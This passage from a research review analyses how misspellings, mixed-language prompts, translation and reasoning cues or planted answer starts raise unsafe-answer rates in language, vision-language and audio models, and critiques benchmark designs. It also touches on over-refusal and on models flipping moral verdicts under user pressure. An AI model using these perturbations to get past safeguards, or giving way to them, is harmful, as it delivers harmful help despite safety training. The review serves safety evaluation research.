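| Model | Failure rate, original wording, one answer | Gain over one answer | Gain over 25 answers, human-set threshold | Gain over 25 answers, threshold of zero |
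|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +13.6 | +5.6 | +15.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +12.1 | +2.5 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +7.0 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +20.2 | +5.8 | +19.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +19.1 | −3.4 | +6.4 |

(The last two columns are for temperature 0.7. The caption of the original results table describes the baseline as a single answer, but the method section specifies 25, and the size of the baseline figures fits that.)

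Repetition alone raised Llama 3 8B's failure rate from 23.6% to 38.7% when 25 answers were sampled for each correctly spelt request. When the original requests get as many attempts as the misspelt ones, the gain from misspelling shrinks under the human-set threshold and reverses for two of the five models. That comparison may understate the effect of misspelling, since one compliant answer in 25 apparently sufficed for the original while a misspelt request needed two or three. A threshold of zero treats both alike, but it exaggerates the gain because the judge's false alarms were much more common for edited requests than for unedited ones. The true effect probably lies between the last two columns. Both are positive for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, so misspelling seems to add something that repetition does not. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, whether misspelling adds anything depends on the threshold.

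Larger models tended to be safer, with exceptions. Qwen 2's failure rate, averaged over the scattered changes, fell from 77.7% at 0.5 billion parameters to 54.8% at 1.5 billion, but rose to 65.8% at 7 billion. Safer models were also not always less affected by misspelling. Vicuna 13B failed on fewer misspelt requests than Vicuna 7B (52.2% against 59.9%), but misspelling raised its failure rate by slightly more (20.2 points against 18.6).

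In a separate text-only test in November 2024, GPT-4o failed on 34.9% of the original requests, and the three types of scattered change raised that rate by 3.6 to 9.3 percentage points. These increases were smaller than for most of the open models, although GPT-4o started with a higher failure rate than several of them. These figures also compare 25 attempts at each changed request with one attempt at the original.

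### Newer text-only results

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested newer models on SORRY-Bench's 20 reworded versions. They report averages for groups of rewordings but no separate figure for misspellings, which belong to a group of six writing styles. *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms and role play in the same group.

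GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0% of requests in their original wording and an average of 19.3% across the six styles. The share rose from 18.2% to 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 23.2% to 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 13.1% to 24.1% for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A larger effect of misspellings could be hidden in these averages if another style lowered the rate. For GPT-5.5, misspellings cannot have raised the rate by more than about nine points, because its worst result in all 20 versions was 26.1%, with slang. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that the original and reworded prompts may also have been run with different settings or judged by different procedures. They tested one version of each request per style, whereas Vega and colleagues used 25, so the small rises do not prove that newer models would do better in the older test.

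### Misspelt questions about pictures

Researchers tested image-text models with typos well before SDEval. A 2022 benchmark has 16 text perturbations, six of them character-level. These imitate typing errors and optical character recognition (OCR) errors, or insert, replace, swap or delete characters at random. The benchmark applies them to harmless captions and tests whether models can still connect each caption with its image.

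Later studies put misspelt questions to models that write answers. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used 1,000 exam questions with pictures, each more than 20 words long. GPT-4o's responses changed in over 30% of cases under each of three kinds of perturbation, including typos, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's changed least. This measures stability, not accuracy, because a changed response may be better or worse than the original. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) measured accuracy for a medical multimodal model. Different kinds of character noise lowered its score on closed questions by 1.84% to 5.35%, but an unrelated sentence lowered it far more, by 19.97%.

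Multimodal models can also be shown words as a picture, which bypasses the text tokenizer. *See the Text* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL 3B on restoring 3,200 scrambled words. The model got 10.94% right when the words were typed and 11.87% when they were in a picture, a difference small enough to be chance. If the tokenizer were the main obstacle, the picture should have helped more, though a small model may be bad at anagrams in either form.

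All of this concerns harmless tasks. Evidence on misspelt harmful requests to multimodal models is thin, and the clearest result is SDEval's typo score for InternVL-Chat-V1.5. Some related safety tests leave the spelling of the typed question unchanged. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), for example, tests over-refusal and robustness in vision-language models, but it alters harmful text inside the image, by shrinking or rotating it, changing the background or translating it. The text-only results cannot substitute for this missing evidence, since a vision-language model may have had different safety training from the language model inside it.

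### Do typos expose keyword matching?

A model that refuses a request and then answers a misspelt version may not have been only matching keywords. The figures from Vega and colleagues allow a rough check. Suppose a model refuses an 80-character request solely because it contains one eight-letter word, and answers if that word is changed at all. At $p$ = 0.05, about nine of the 25 variants would alter the word, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 50,000. If either of two such words were enough to trigger a refusal, both would have to change in the same variant, which would still happen at least once for 93% of requests. A pure keyword matcher would therefore answer at least one variant of nearly every request it had originally refused.

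The actual models showed a much smaller rise in failures. Even if a single compliant label counts as a failure, the net rise at temperature 0 is about 16% of the originally refused requests for Llama 3.1, between 26% and 40% for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, and 54% for Qwen 2. Exact keyword matching therefore cannot explain most of their refusals. It could still explain some of the failures, and a model might also match words loosely enough to catch slight misspellings.

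The models that failed must usually have understood enough to give the requested help, since a model that badly misread the request would have trouble fulfilling it, and the judge compared each answer with the original request. This weighs against the rival explanation that noise makes the model worse at understanding the request. Good models also read misspelt text well. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites translation tests in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient to misspellings as people are. A model might still partly misunderstand a request, grasping what kind of text the user wants but missing the detail that makes it harmful.

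Vega and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that misspelt text keeps its meaning but looks unlike the examples in safety training. As evidence, they note that scattered changes, which break up more of the original tokens, work better than inserted strings. But keyword matching would produce the same pattern, because a string inserted at the start or end leaves every keyword intact. Impaired reading would also produce it.

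Checking which word contains the typo also does not show whether a model recognises harmful content or only matches words. *Adv-BERT* tested a sentiment classifier, not refusals. One typo in the word that most influenced the model cut its accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in the least influential word cut it only to 91.7%. If a harmful request gets past a model only when the typo is in the alarming word, the model may have been matching that word, or it may have needed the word to understand the sentence, as any reader would.

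A better test adds two tasks. In one, the model corrects the spelling of the misspelt request without answering it, much like the error-correction test in *LiteToken*. In the other, it answers a harmless question of similar structure with typos in the same places. If the model does both well but no longer refuses the harmful request, poor reading is an unlikely cause. The location of the typos can then help identify the cause. If the model relies on keyword matching, it should fail only when the alarming word changes, whereas if unfamiliar spelling is the problem, it should also fail sometimes when the typos fall elsewhere. Even then, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a text-only study, warns that two perturbations can change a model's output in similar ways while disrupting different parts of its internal processing.

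The harmless question also guards against the opposite error, in which the noise itself triggers a refusal. One of the 17 models, a version of Zephyr 7B, had extra training to resist requests with nonsense strings attached. When Vega and colleagues added random strings to 80 harmless prompts, this model refused more of them as the strings got longer, often with the stock refusal from its training.

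## Several languages in one prompt

Changing a prompt's language replaces its words entirely, whereas a misspelt word usually still resembles the original. A model may therefore not understand the request, which makes it harder for a tester to tell whether the model is being careful or has not understood. There are several ways to change a prompt's language, shown here on a harmless question.

| Change | Example |
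|---|---|
| None | Where can I return this library book on Monday? |
| Translation | Wo kann ich dieses Bibliotheksbuch am Montag zurückgeben? |
| Mixing, with German grammar | Wo kann ich dieses library book am Monday zurückgeben? |
| Mixing, with English grammar | Where can I return this Bibliotheksbuch on Montag? |
| Added foreign sentence | Where can I return this library book on Monday? Das Wetter ist heute schön. |
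| Free mix of six languages | Where puis-je вернуть this 图书馆 책 on 月曜日? |

Translation tests whether a model's safety training carries over to another language. Adding a foreign sentence (here a remark about the weather) leaves the English request intact, so it mostly tests whether the addition distracts the model. Mixing languages within a sentence requires the model to combine words from two or more languages to understand it.

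### Which language supplies the grammar

When bilingual people mix languages in a sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar and the other some of the words. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) calls the first the matrix language. In "Wo kann ich dieses library book am Monday zurückgeben?", the matrix language is German. The main verb comes last, as German requires, and English supplies only the nouns.

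Tests mix languages in quite different ways. Ceccatelli and colleagues replace 40% to 60% of the words, and whenever English is one of the two languages, the other supplies the grammar. *Beyond English* (2026) uses a lighter mixture for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. It puts one to three English nouns or verbs into a harmless instruction in another language and keeps the word order. The mixed prompts in the August 2026 study instead have Chinese noun phrases in English sentences. A model might handle English grammar better than that of another language, so a result for one mixture may not hold for another.

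*SDEval* specifies no matrix language for its six-language mixtures, so they could look like the last example in the table. Testing a model with such a sentence can show that its safety depends on familiar wording. But few people would write that way, so the test reveals little about how the model treats bilingual users. The sentence is also much harder for a model to read than a two-language mixture.

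### Text-only tests since 2023

Yong and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often when they were translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The same year, Deng and colleagues compiled 315 harmful English requests, translated them by hand into nine languages, and found that models were more likely to give unsafe answers in those languages than in English.

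Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, built a mixed-language test from those 315 requests. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of a request and asked it to combine them into one. The results contain 7.8 languages on average, with English making up about a fifth of the tokens. GPT-4o also judged the answers, deciding separately whether each was unsafe, whether it contained a refusal, and whether the model had understood the request. These are the main results for six models, in text only:

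| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Javanese | Unsafe, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 29.52% | 94.16% | 65.40% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 26.03% | 89.05% | 67.22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 3.18% | 95.43% | 80.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28% | 28.59% | 33.63% | 97.18% | 78.11% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45% | 41.11% | 46.74% | 90.16% | 85.14% |
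| Mistral 7B | 18.13% | 37.17% | 43.17% | 91.08% | 70.18% |

On average, the unsafe rate more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% in the mixed form. (The paper's abstract puts the increase at 46.7%, which does not follow from these figures but matches Qwen 1.5's mixed rate, so it may be a mistake.) An earlier method that switches language between sentences averaged 28.0%.

The models understood the mixed-language requests less well, which should have made unsafe answers rarer, so misunderstanding hid part of the effect of mixing languages. If every unsafe answer came from a request the model had understood, the share of understood requests that got unsafe answers rose from about 15% to about 41%.

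In English, 99.18% of GPT-4o's answers contained a refusal, yet 13.65% were judged unsafe, so more than nine in ten of the unsafe answers must also have contained a refusal. Either GPT-4o declined and then gave harmful details, or the judge was too strict. In the mixed form, refusals fell to 54.18%, so the unsafe answers need not have contained one. Outright compliance may therefore have risen by more than the unsafe rate did.

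Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with a lower unsafe rate for mixed requests than for Javanese ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect contamination, because most of the original requests come from a collection that Anthropic had published. That would fit Claude's unsafe rates in single languages, which were very low in English and much higher in Korean (13.40%).

In further runs with GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the unsafe rate rose with the number of languages and with the share of low-resource ones. The average unsafe rate for the mixed form fell from 30.4% with human translations to 26.2% with translations by a language model, although five of the six models understood the machine translations better. Yoo and colleagues think the human translators used more slang and indirect expressions, and that the machine's formal wording made the harm easier to spot. *SDEval* also has a language model write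 its mixed prompts, so it may understate the effect of prompts mixed by people.

### Apparent safety in Bengali and Urdu

Safety by failure can make a model look safest in the languages it handles worst. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found this when they compared three open vision-language models in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. The developers of PALO and PARROT added multilingual ability late, by fine-tuning on multilingual instructions about images. Qwen3-VL builds on a strongly multilingual language model and was trained on multilingual data at several stages.

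The test used 1,680 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench, an English benchmark. Several language models translated each question into 11 other languages, an automatic check translated the results back into English, and native or proficient speakers picked the final version. For the first experiment, Malik and colleagues sent every question with a plain black image, so that the picture added no information. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers.

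In English, Spanish, French and Chinese, PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of the questions. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused in those two languages, so the lower rates are not evidence that it recognised the harm better. It described things that were not in the black image, repeated filler phrases or wrote about something else. Under the judge's instructions, gibberish counted as safe, so the unsafe rate alone could not distinguish these answers from refusals.

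Qwen3-VL showed the reverse pattern, giving unsafe answers to 3% of the questions in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. It was much safer than PALO in English, but in Bengali it gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as PALO. Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL understands Bengali well enough to carry out a harmful request, so its weaker safety training in that language leads to unsafe answers.

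This comparison cannot prove the explanation, because Qwen3-VL differs from PALO in much more than its ability in Bengali. A second experiment gives better evidence by changing only the language of the question. The harmful request appeared as writing in the picture, and the typed question was harmless. PALO's unsafe rate reached 35% when the writing was in English but stayed between 0% and 4% when it was in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, again with almost no refusals. Malik and colleagues then typed the question in English and left the writing in the other language. Unsafe answers became more common in several languages, for both PALO and PARROT. Since the models and pictures had not changed, the earlier low rates cannot be explained by the models consistently rejecting the harmful content.

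Malik and colleagues describe Qwen3-VL's own safety as genuine across languages, a stronger claim than their figures for writing in pictures support. Depending on the languages, 5% to 16% of its answers were unsafe and 4% to 21% were refusals, so at least 63% were neither. Some of these may have been sensible, harmless replies, but others may have been failures to read the writing, as with PALO.

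### A hundred thousand image-text pairs in ten languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, first released in January 2026) tested translation on a larger scale. The benchmark has 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. At least two people reviewed each of the original 145,440 pairs, and the review removed 45,000.

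In roughly half of the pairs, the harm is mainly in the picture and the question sounds fairly innocent. For these pairs, the researchers translated both the question and any writing in the image. In the other half, the typed request is openly harmful and the picture shows a related but harmless scene. For those, they translated only the request.

They tested 11 open vision-language models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, using GPT-5 as the judge. People agreed with its labels on 93.41% of 3,840 checked answers. The researchers classed only English and Chinese as high-resource languages and compared them with the other eight.

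| Where the harm mainly lies | Unsafe answers, English and Chinese | Unsafe answers, other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 34.39% | 31.72% |
| In the text | 44.14% | 47.94% |
| Both kinds together | 39.34% | 39.96% |

Language affects the results even though the combined rates are nearly identical, because two opposite differences offset each other. Shi and colleagues attribute these differences to two separate weaknesses. To act on a harmful picture, a model must read it correctly and connect it with the question, which it does better in English and Chinese. Openly harmful text is easier to understand, so the weaker safety training in other languages matters more.

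On this account, the rate for harmful pictures is lower in the other eight languages partly because models fail to understand the input. In one published example, a model gave harmful help in English but misread the Arabic version of the picture, so its answer was irrelevant and harmless. The researchers suspect a similar cause for the low overall rate in Norwegian. They did not test these explanations with a separate measure of understanding.

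Each of the two differences holds for six of the seven model series in the study. The exceptions are Gemma 3, which was less safe in English and Chinese even when the harm was in the text (36.43% against 29.24%), and Qwen3-VL, which was less safe in the other eight languages even when the harm was in the picture (29.84% against 26.37%). One would expect the Qwen3-VL result if the model understands those languages well enough that it no longer avoids harmful answers by misunderstanding the prompt, which agrees with the June 2026 study.

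For harmful text, the gap between the language groups grew with each generation of Qwen's vision-language models:

| Generation | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.77% | 70.27% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 |

Both groups became much safer, but English and Chinese improved faster. The commercial model Gemini 3 showed a similar gap, with unsafe rates of 14.67% for English and Chinese and 28.08% for the other languages. A tester who checked only English would overestimate how safe these models are for people who use other languages.

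The grouping is rather crude because it puts French, German, Spanish and Japanese with Finnish and Norwegian, which have far less text online. None of the ten languages is as scarce in training data as Javanese or Swahili, so the benchmark cannot show how models behave in the languages where the 2023 studies found the worst results.

### Harmless questions in the same mixture

As with misspellings, harmless questions in the same form can expose safety by failure, provided they are about as difficult to read as the harmful ones. The two answers together suggest an explanation:

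| Harmful request, mixed languages | Harmless request, mixed languages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers well | The model recognises the harm despite the mixture |
| Helps with the harm | Answers well | It understands the request but misses the harm or ignores it |
| Gives an irrelevant answer | Gives an irrelevant answer | Safety by failure |
| Refuses | Refuses | It reacts to the mixture itself, or refuses too much in general |

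Ceccatelli and colleagues used this design with nine audio language models, which take speech as input. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, recorded them with a synthetic voice in five European languages, and made mixed versions for all ten language pairs. The judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer to a harmful request as a refusal, an irrelevant answer or a harmful one.

| Language of the harmful request | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | Harmful answers |
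|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% |

Mixing English with one other language made little difference, but with two other languages, refusals fell by almost 12 points. About three fifths of the lost refusals became irrelevant answers and the rest became harmful ones.

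Irrelevant answers to harmless requests rose from 4.6% in a single language to 16.7% with two languages other than English, which confirms that the models understood less. If they misunderstood harmful requests equally often, and never gave harmful help when they misunderstood, the rate of harmful answers among understood requests would have risen from about 17% to about 25%. Like the comprehension scores in the text-only study, this suggests that the raw figures understate the loss of safety.

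Voxtral, an open model, shows the difference between understanding and safety most clearly. When prompts mixed two languages other than English, it responded correctly to 68.5% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 49.83% of the harmful ones. SALMoNN's low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence that it recognised harm. The rate fell from 24.80% in one language to 10.67% in these mixtures, but the model refused 61.8% of the harmless requests even in a single language and scored only 3.84% on a speech transcription test.

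Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 2.72% of requests in a single language, 2.58% of those in a mixture that included English, and 7.92% of those in a mixture without English. In the August 2026 text study, mixing English and Chinese made the same model safer. The results are compatible because the rate of harmful answers rose only in mixtures without English, but the model may also respond differently to speech and text.

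Part of the increase across models may come from leaving out English rather than from mixing languages, because the single-language average includes English, which was usually the safest language. Comparing German–Italian mixtures with pure German and pure Italian would avoid this problem. The judge was also least reliable on the pair without English that it was checked on, where it agreed with people on 76.7% of answers. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was irrelevant or harmful, which affects the harmful-answer rate. The fall in refusals is more certain, because the judge and the annotators almost never confused a refusal with harmful help.

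Yoo and colleagues also tested 300 harmless general-knowledge questions in their text-only study. The six models' average comprehension fell from 97.2% in English to 81.3% in the mixed form on these questions, and from 92.8% to 74.4% on harmful requests. Yoo and colleagues infer that unsafe content makes mixed language harder to understand. That inference is weak because the harmless questions cover unrelated subjects and use four different languages, including German and Japanese in place of Thai and Javanese.

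The studies with pictures lack an equally good control:

| Study | Input | Language change | Harmless requests in the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | Text | Mixture of up to ten languages | Yes, but on other subjects and partly in other languages |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text | English with Chinese noun phrases | Yes, to count false refusals |
| Ceccatelli and colleagues | Speech | Mixture of two languages | Yes, matched to the harmful ones |
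| Malik and colleagues | Text and image | Translation, and an English question about foreign writing | No |
| Shi and colleagues | Text and image | Translation | Yes, to count false refusals |
| *SDEval* | Text and image | Mixture of up to six languages | No |

Counting false refusals helps to identify an overcautious model, but it does not detect safety by failure, because a model that answers a harmless question with nonsense has not refused it. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, false refusals averaged 1.93% in English and Chinese and 2.82% in the other languages, but these rates do not measure how many of the remaining answers made sense.

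Very few safety tests combine pictures with sentences that mix languages. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on mixed-language text, lists both safety and visual processing as underexplored areas. *Going PLACES* (2026) uses mixed-language prompts that people wrote for image generators, but it tests text filters rather than a model that reads pictures. Translating the foreign parts into English changed the verdict of one filter, ShieldGemma, from safe to unsafe for 2.13% of the prompts. The filter called over 90% of prompts safe with or without translation, so this small share is not negligible compared with the number it flagged.

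*SDEval*'s language-mixing score for InternVL-Chat-V1.5 appears to be the only published safety result for mixed-language sentences paired with an image. Mixing languages barely raised attack success, but the test included no harmless questions in the same mixture, so the result may reflect a failure to process the text rather than recognition of harmful content.

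## Prompts that ask for reasoning or supply it

Chain-of-thought injection, unlike misspelling or translation, leaves the words of the request unchanged. The term covers three different manipulations. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a drooping houseplant in waterlogged soil and asks, "Does this plant need more water?" The right answer is no.

| Manipulation | What the tester adds | What the test measures |
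|---|---|---|
| Cue to reason | "Answer step by step." | Whether a change of procedure changes the answer |
| Supplied justification | "Drooping leaves always mean that a plant is thirsty." | Whether the model resists a bad argument |
| Planted start | The opening words of the model's own reasoning or answer | Whether the model stays consistent with a start that it did not write |

The justification, unlike the cue, makes a claim about the plant, and a model that takes the wet soil into account should reject that claim. Writing the opening of the model's response for it works because the model continues from that text, and if the opening gives a verdict, the most likely continuation agrees with it. Ordinary chatbot users usually cannot write part of the model's response, but anyone who runs an open model can do so.

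*SDEval* tests prompts that ask for reasoning but not prompts that supply it. Asking for reasoning led InternVL-Chat-V1.5 to give about nine fewer perfect answers per hundred and barely raised attack success. A model could do well on that test and still accept any justification a user supplies.

### A cue that undid a safety improvement

The best-known result on the cue "Let's think step by step" is older and comes from text-only models. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put 200 openly harmful questions to three versions of GPT-3, with and without the cue. They sampled five sets of answers and labelled each answer by hand as encouraging or discouraging the harmful behaviour.

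| Model | Discouraging answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

The cue reduced how often the models discouraged harm by an average of 19.4 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from text-davinci-003. The two older versions already encouraged harm most of the time, so their rates had little room to fall. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with a better form of reinforcement learning, discouraged harm 59 points more often than its predecessor, but the cue removed 53 points of that advantage.

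In the paper's printed examples, the cue comes right after "A:", which marks the start of the answer. The cue is therefore partly a planted start, because the model has to continue from a sentence that already agrees to work on the question, so a refusal would be awkward. *SDEval* puts its cue in the user's question instead. Some of the 53-point drop may come from the cue's position, which a tester could check by moving the cue to the end of the question.

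The cue is also ambiguous. "How do I repot this plant? Answer step by step" sounds like a request for numbered instructions, which a model can write without deliberating. Consistent with this, Shaikh and colleagues found that the reasoning in the answers they read laid out the harmful behaviour step by step. Only 13% of the examples included any hesitation, and the model usually went on to help anyway. When a model encouraged harm both with and without the cue, the answer with the cue was more detailed.

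Their results on stereotypes were more mixed. Models had to choose between a stereotype, its opposite and "unknown", which was the correct answer. The cue lowered the share of "unknown" answers from text-davinci-002 by about 18 percentage points on average, but slightly raised it for text-davinci-003. When the prompt also told text-davinci-003 to treat people equally and not to guess, it chose "unknown" at least 95% of the time, with or without the cue. The researchers did not try a similar instruction on the harmful questions.

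*SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023) also reports mixed results. Its 10,360 text-only prompts describe everyday situations, most involving a person with one of 93 stigmatised attributes, such as facial scars or living in a trailer park. Each prompt asks a yes/no question, such as whether to hire that person, and for most prompts the ideal answer is "can't tell". With the cue, the share of biased answers rose from 45.0% to 49.2% for the model Flan-T5 and fell from 59.2% to 48.3% for Flan-UL2.

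The two conditions differed in more than the cue. Without the cue, the models always picked the most probable token and had to answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". With it, they chose tokens partly at random and wrote freely, and a program extracted the verdict. Changing the random seed alone could move the share of biased answers by more than ten points.

Flan-T5's separate answers are more informative than its total:

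| Flan-T5's answers | "Yes" | "No" | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" would be biased, no cue | 5.2% | 87.5% | 7.4% |
| "No" would be biased, no cue | 22.3% | 69.2% | 8.5% |
| "Yes" would be biased, with cue | 42.3% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| "No" would be biased, with cue | 40.8% | 53.5% | 4.8% |

Without the cue, Flan-T5 mostly answered "no". With the cue and random sampling, it answered "can't tell" even less often, and its mixture of answers was almost the same whichever answer was biased. The small rise in the total therefore combines two large changes in opposite directions, and neither seems to reflect better or worse judgement about the people described.

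### Models that reason without a cue

Those older models usually answered straight away unless a prompt asked them to reason. Many newer models reason by default, so the cue "answer step by step" asks for something they already do. If the cue has no effect on such a model, the tester learns very little about how reasoning affects its safety. The cue may still change the layout of the answer. *SDEval*'s published score for the cue comes from a 2024 model that does not reason by default, so it cannot establish the cue's effect on newer models that do.

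A better test would use a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and run it with and without the cue in both settings. If the cue works by making the model reason, it should have an effect when reasoning is off and little effect when reasoning is on. If the effect is the same in both settings, it more likely comes from the extra detail or the numbered layout.

Two other added sentences would help to narrow this down. An irrelevant one of similar length, such as "Answer in British English", would show how much any addition matters. "Give your decision first, then explain it step by step" would keep the answer about as long, but with reasoning switched off, the explanation would come too late to influence the decision. The tester would also need to add the same sentences to harmless questions, as with the other perturbations.

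### Arguments that should not change the verdict

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested supplied justifications and planted starts on multimodal models. Its benchmark has 2,566 real-world scenes, each with a picture and a text. The models had to say whether the behaviour was morally wrong, answering only A or B. The researchers then repeated the question with five perturbations, three in the text and two in the picture, and counted how often the verdict flipped.

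The 23 open models came from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families, had between 2 and 38 billion parameters, and all ran at temperature 0. The flip rates below are averages over the models and over three kinds of moral question (personal, interpersonal and societal).

| Perturbation | What the researchers did | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Added one or two sentences of invented background | 42.5% |
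| Planted start | Began the model's answer with the opposite verdict | 62.8% |
| User denial | Told the model up to five times that its verdict was wrong | 59.1% |
| Writing in the picture | Put the invented background into the image | 24.7% |
| Visual hint | Put a tick or a cross in a corner of the image | 12.5% |

The average over all five is 40.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' moral judgements are fragile, but some perturbations support this more clearly than others.

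Persuasion is the closest to a supplied justification, but like a bad paraphrase, it can change the situation being judged. For a picture of someone taking an umbrella from a stand outside a café, "The café has plenty of umbrellas" is a poor excuse, but "The café lends these umbrellas to anyone who needs one" makes the behaviour acceptable, so a sensible judge would change the verdict. Liu and colleagues meant to add only background that left the moral question unchanged, but they asked the model that wrote it for a time, place or culture in which the opposite verdict would be right. Some of the 42.5% are therefore probably reasonable responses to new information, and the flip rate cannot separate these from failures.

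In user denial, the follow-up message gives no argument and just insists that the verdict is wrong and that the model must give the other one. Denial still flipped more verdicts than the invented background did, although the comparison is a little unfair because denial had up to five chances to flip each verdict and a single flip was enough. Most of the flips came within the first two rounds. A model restricted to one letter also cannot say that it is giving the demanded answer despite disagreeing, so the result may show obedience to an instruction as much as a change of moral judgement.

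A single score for chain-of-thought injection would be misleading, because a model can resist one form of it and not another. Planted starts flipped only about 5% of InternVL3.5-14B's verdicts, the lowest rate of any model, but persuasion flipped about 63%, the highest. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the pattern was reversed, with about 90% flipped by planted starts and 37% by persuasion. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Under user denial, the flip rate rose from about 72% to 88% between the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from about 51% to 14% between the smallest and largest versions of InternVL3.

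The researchers also tried to restore the original verdicts with extra prompts. A reminder to follow safety policies restored 21.6% of the flipped verdicts. Asking the model to restate the input and look for attempts at manipulation before judging restored 31.1%, and asking it to review its answer against its ethical guidelines restored 37.6%.

These figures count only verdicts that had already flipped. A model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would also restore many of them, but it would reverse correct verdicts too. To rule this out, a tester would have to ask for the same review after the unperturbed questions. Changing a moral verdict is also not the same as giving harmful help.

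### Reasoning models compared with their base models

All these tests change the prompt. Researchers can also study the effect of reasoning by comparing a model trained to reason with its base model. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 multimodal reasoning models, seven of them alongside their base models. Three of the five benchmarks contain harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. The other two, including SIUO, test whether a model notices danger in an innocent-looking combination of picture and text.

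The middle column below shows the average change across the three benchmarks of disguised requests. A positive number there means more unsafe answers, but in the last column it means a better safety score.

| Reasoning model (base model) | Unsafe answers to disguised requests, change in points | SIUO safety score, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka (InternVL-2.5-8B) | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| LMM-R1 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | +3.9 | −3.0 |
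| LlamaV-o1 (Llama 3.2 Vision 11B) | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking (Kimi-VL) | +10.6 | +10.9 |
| R1-Onevision (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | +12.6 | −12.6 |
| Mulberry-Llama (Llama 3.2 Vision 11B) | +15.1 | +0.6 |
| LLaVA-CoT (Llama 3.2 Vision 11B) | +30.2 | −10.2 |

On average, unsafe answers to disguised requests rose by 11.5 points. Lou and colleagues add that long reasoning sometimes improves a model's awareness of danger, but most of the evidence for this comes from Kimi-VL-Thinking. Across the seven pairs, the SIUO score fell by 2.5 points, and scores on the other awareness benchmark hardly changed. The researchers name MM-Eureka among the models that improved, but its score did not rise on either benchmark.

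Reasoning alone cannot explain the losses. LlamaV-o1, Mulberry-Llama and LLaVA-CoT all started from the same base model and all write out their reasoning, yet their average increases range from 9 to 30 points. The difference must come from how their developers trained them, including the kind of reasoning they learnt to write. The four models without a base for comparison also varied widely. On one set of disguised requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning gave unsafe answers 32.2% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 89.8%.

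*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning often weakens the safety of multimodal models. It attributes this to training that rewards correct answers and puts accuracy ahead of safety. This explanation is plausible but fits the 2025 comparison poorly, because the two models with the smallest changes, MM-Eureka and LMM-R1, both learnt to reason through rule-based reinforcement learning. Two models are too few to reject the explanation, though, and LMM-R1's base model was already so unsafe that its safety had less room to deteriorate.

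A cleaner experiment would train the base model again on the same questions and final answers, without the reasoning. If the retrained model lost as much safety as the reasoning model, the extra training would be the cause. If it stayed safe, learning to reason would be the more likely cause.

### Safe reasoning followed by unsafe answers

If harmful reasoning leads models to harmful answers, safe reasoning should usually come before safe answers. Lou and colleagues labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately for one set of disguised requests. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

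| Model | Unsafe answers after safe reasoning | Unsafe answers after unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 68% | 75% |
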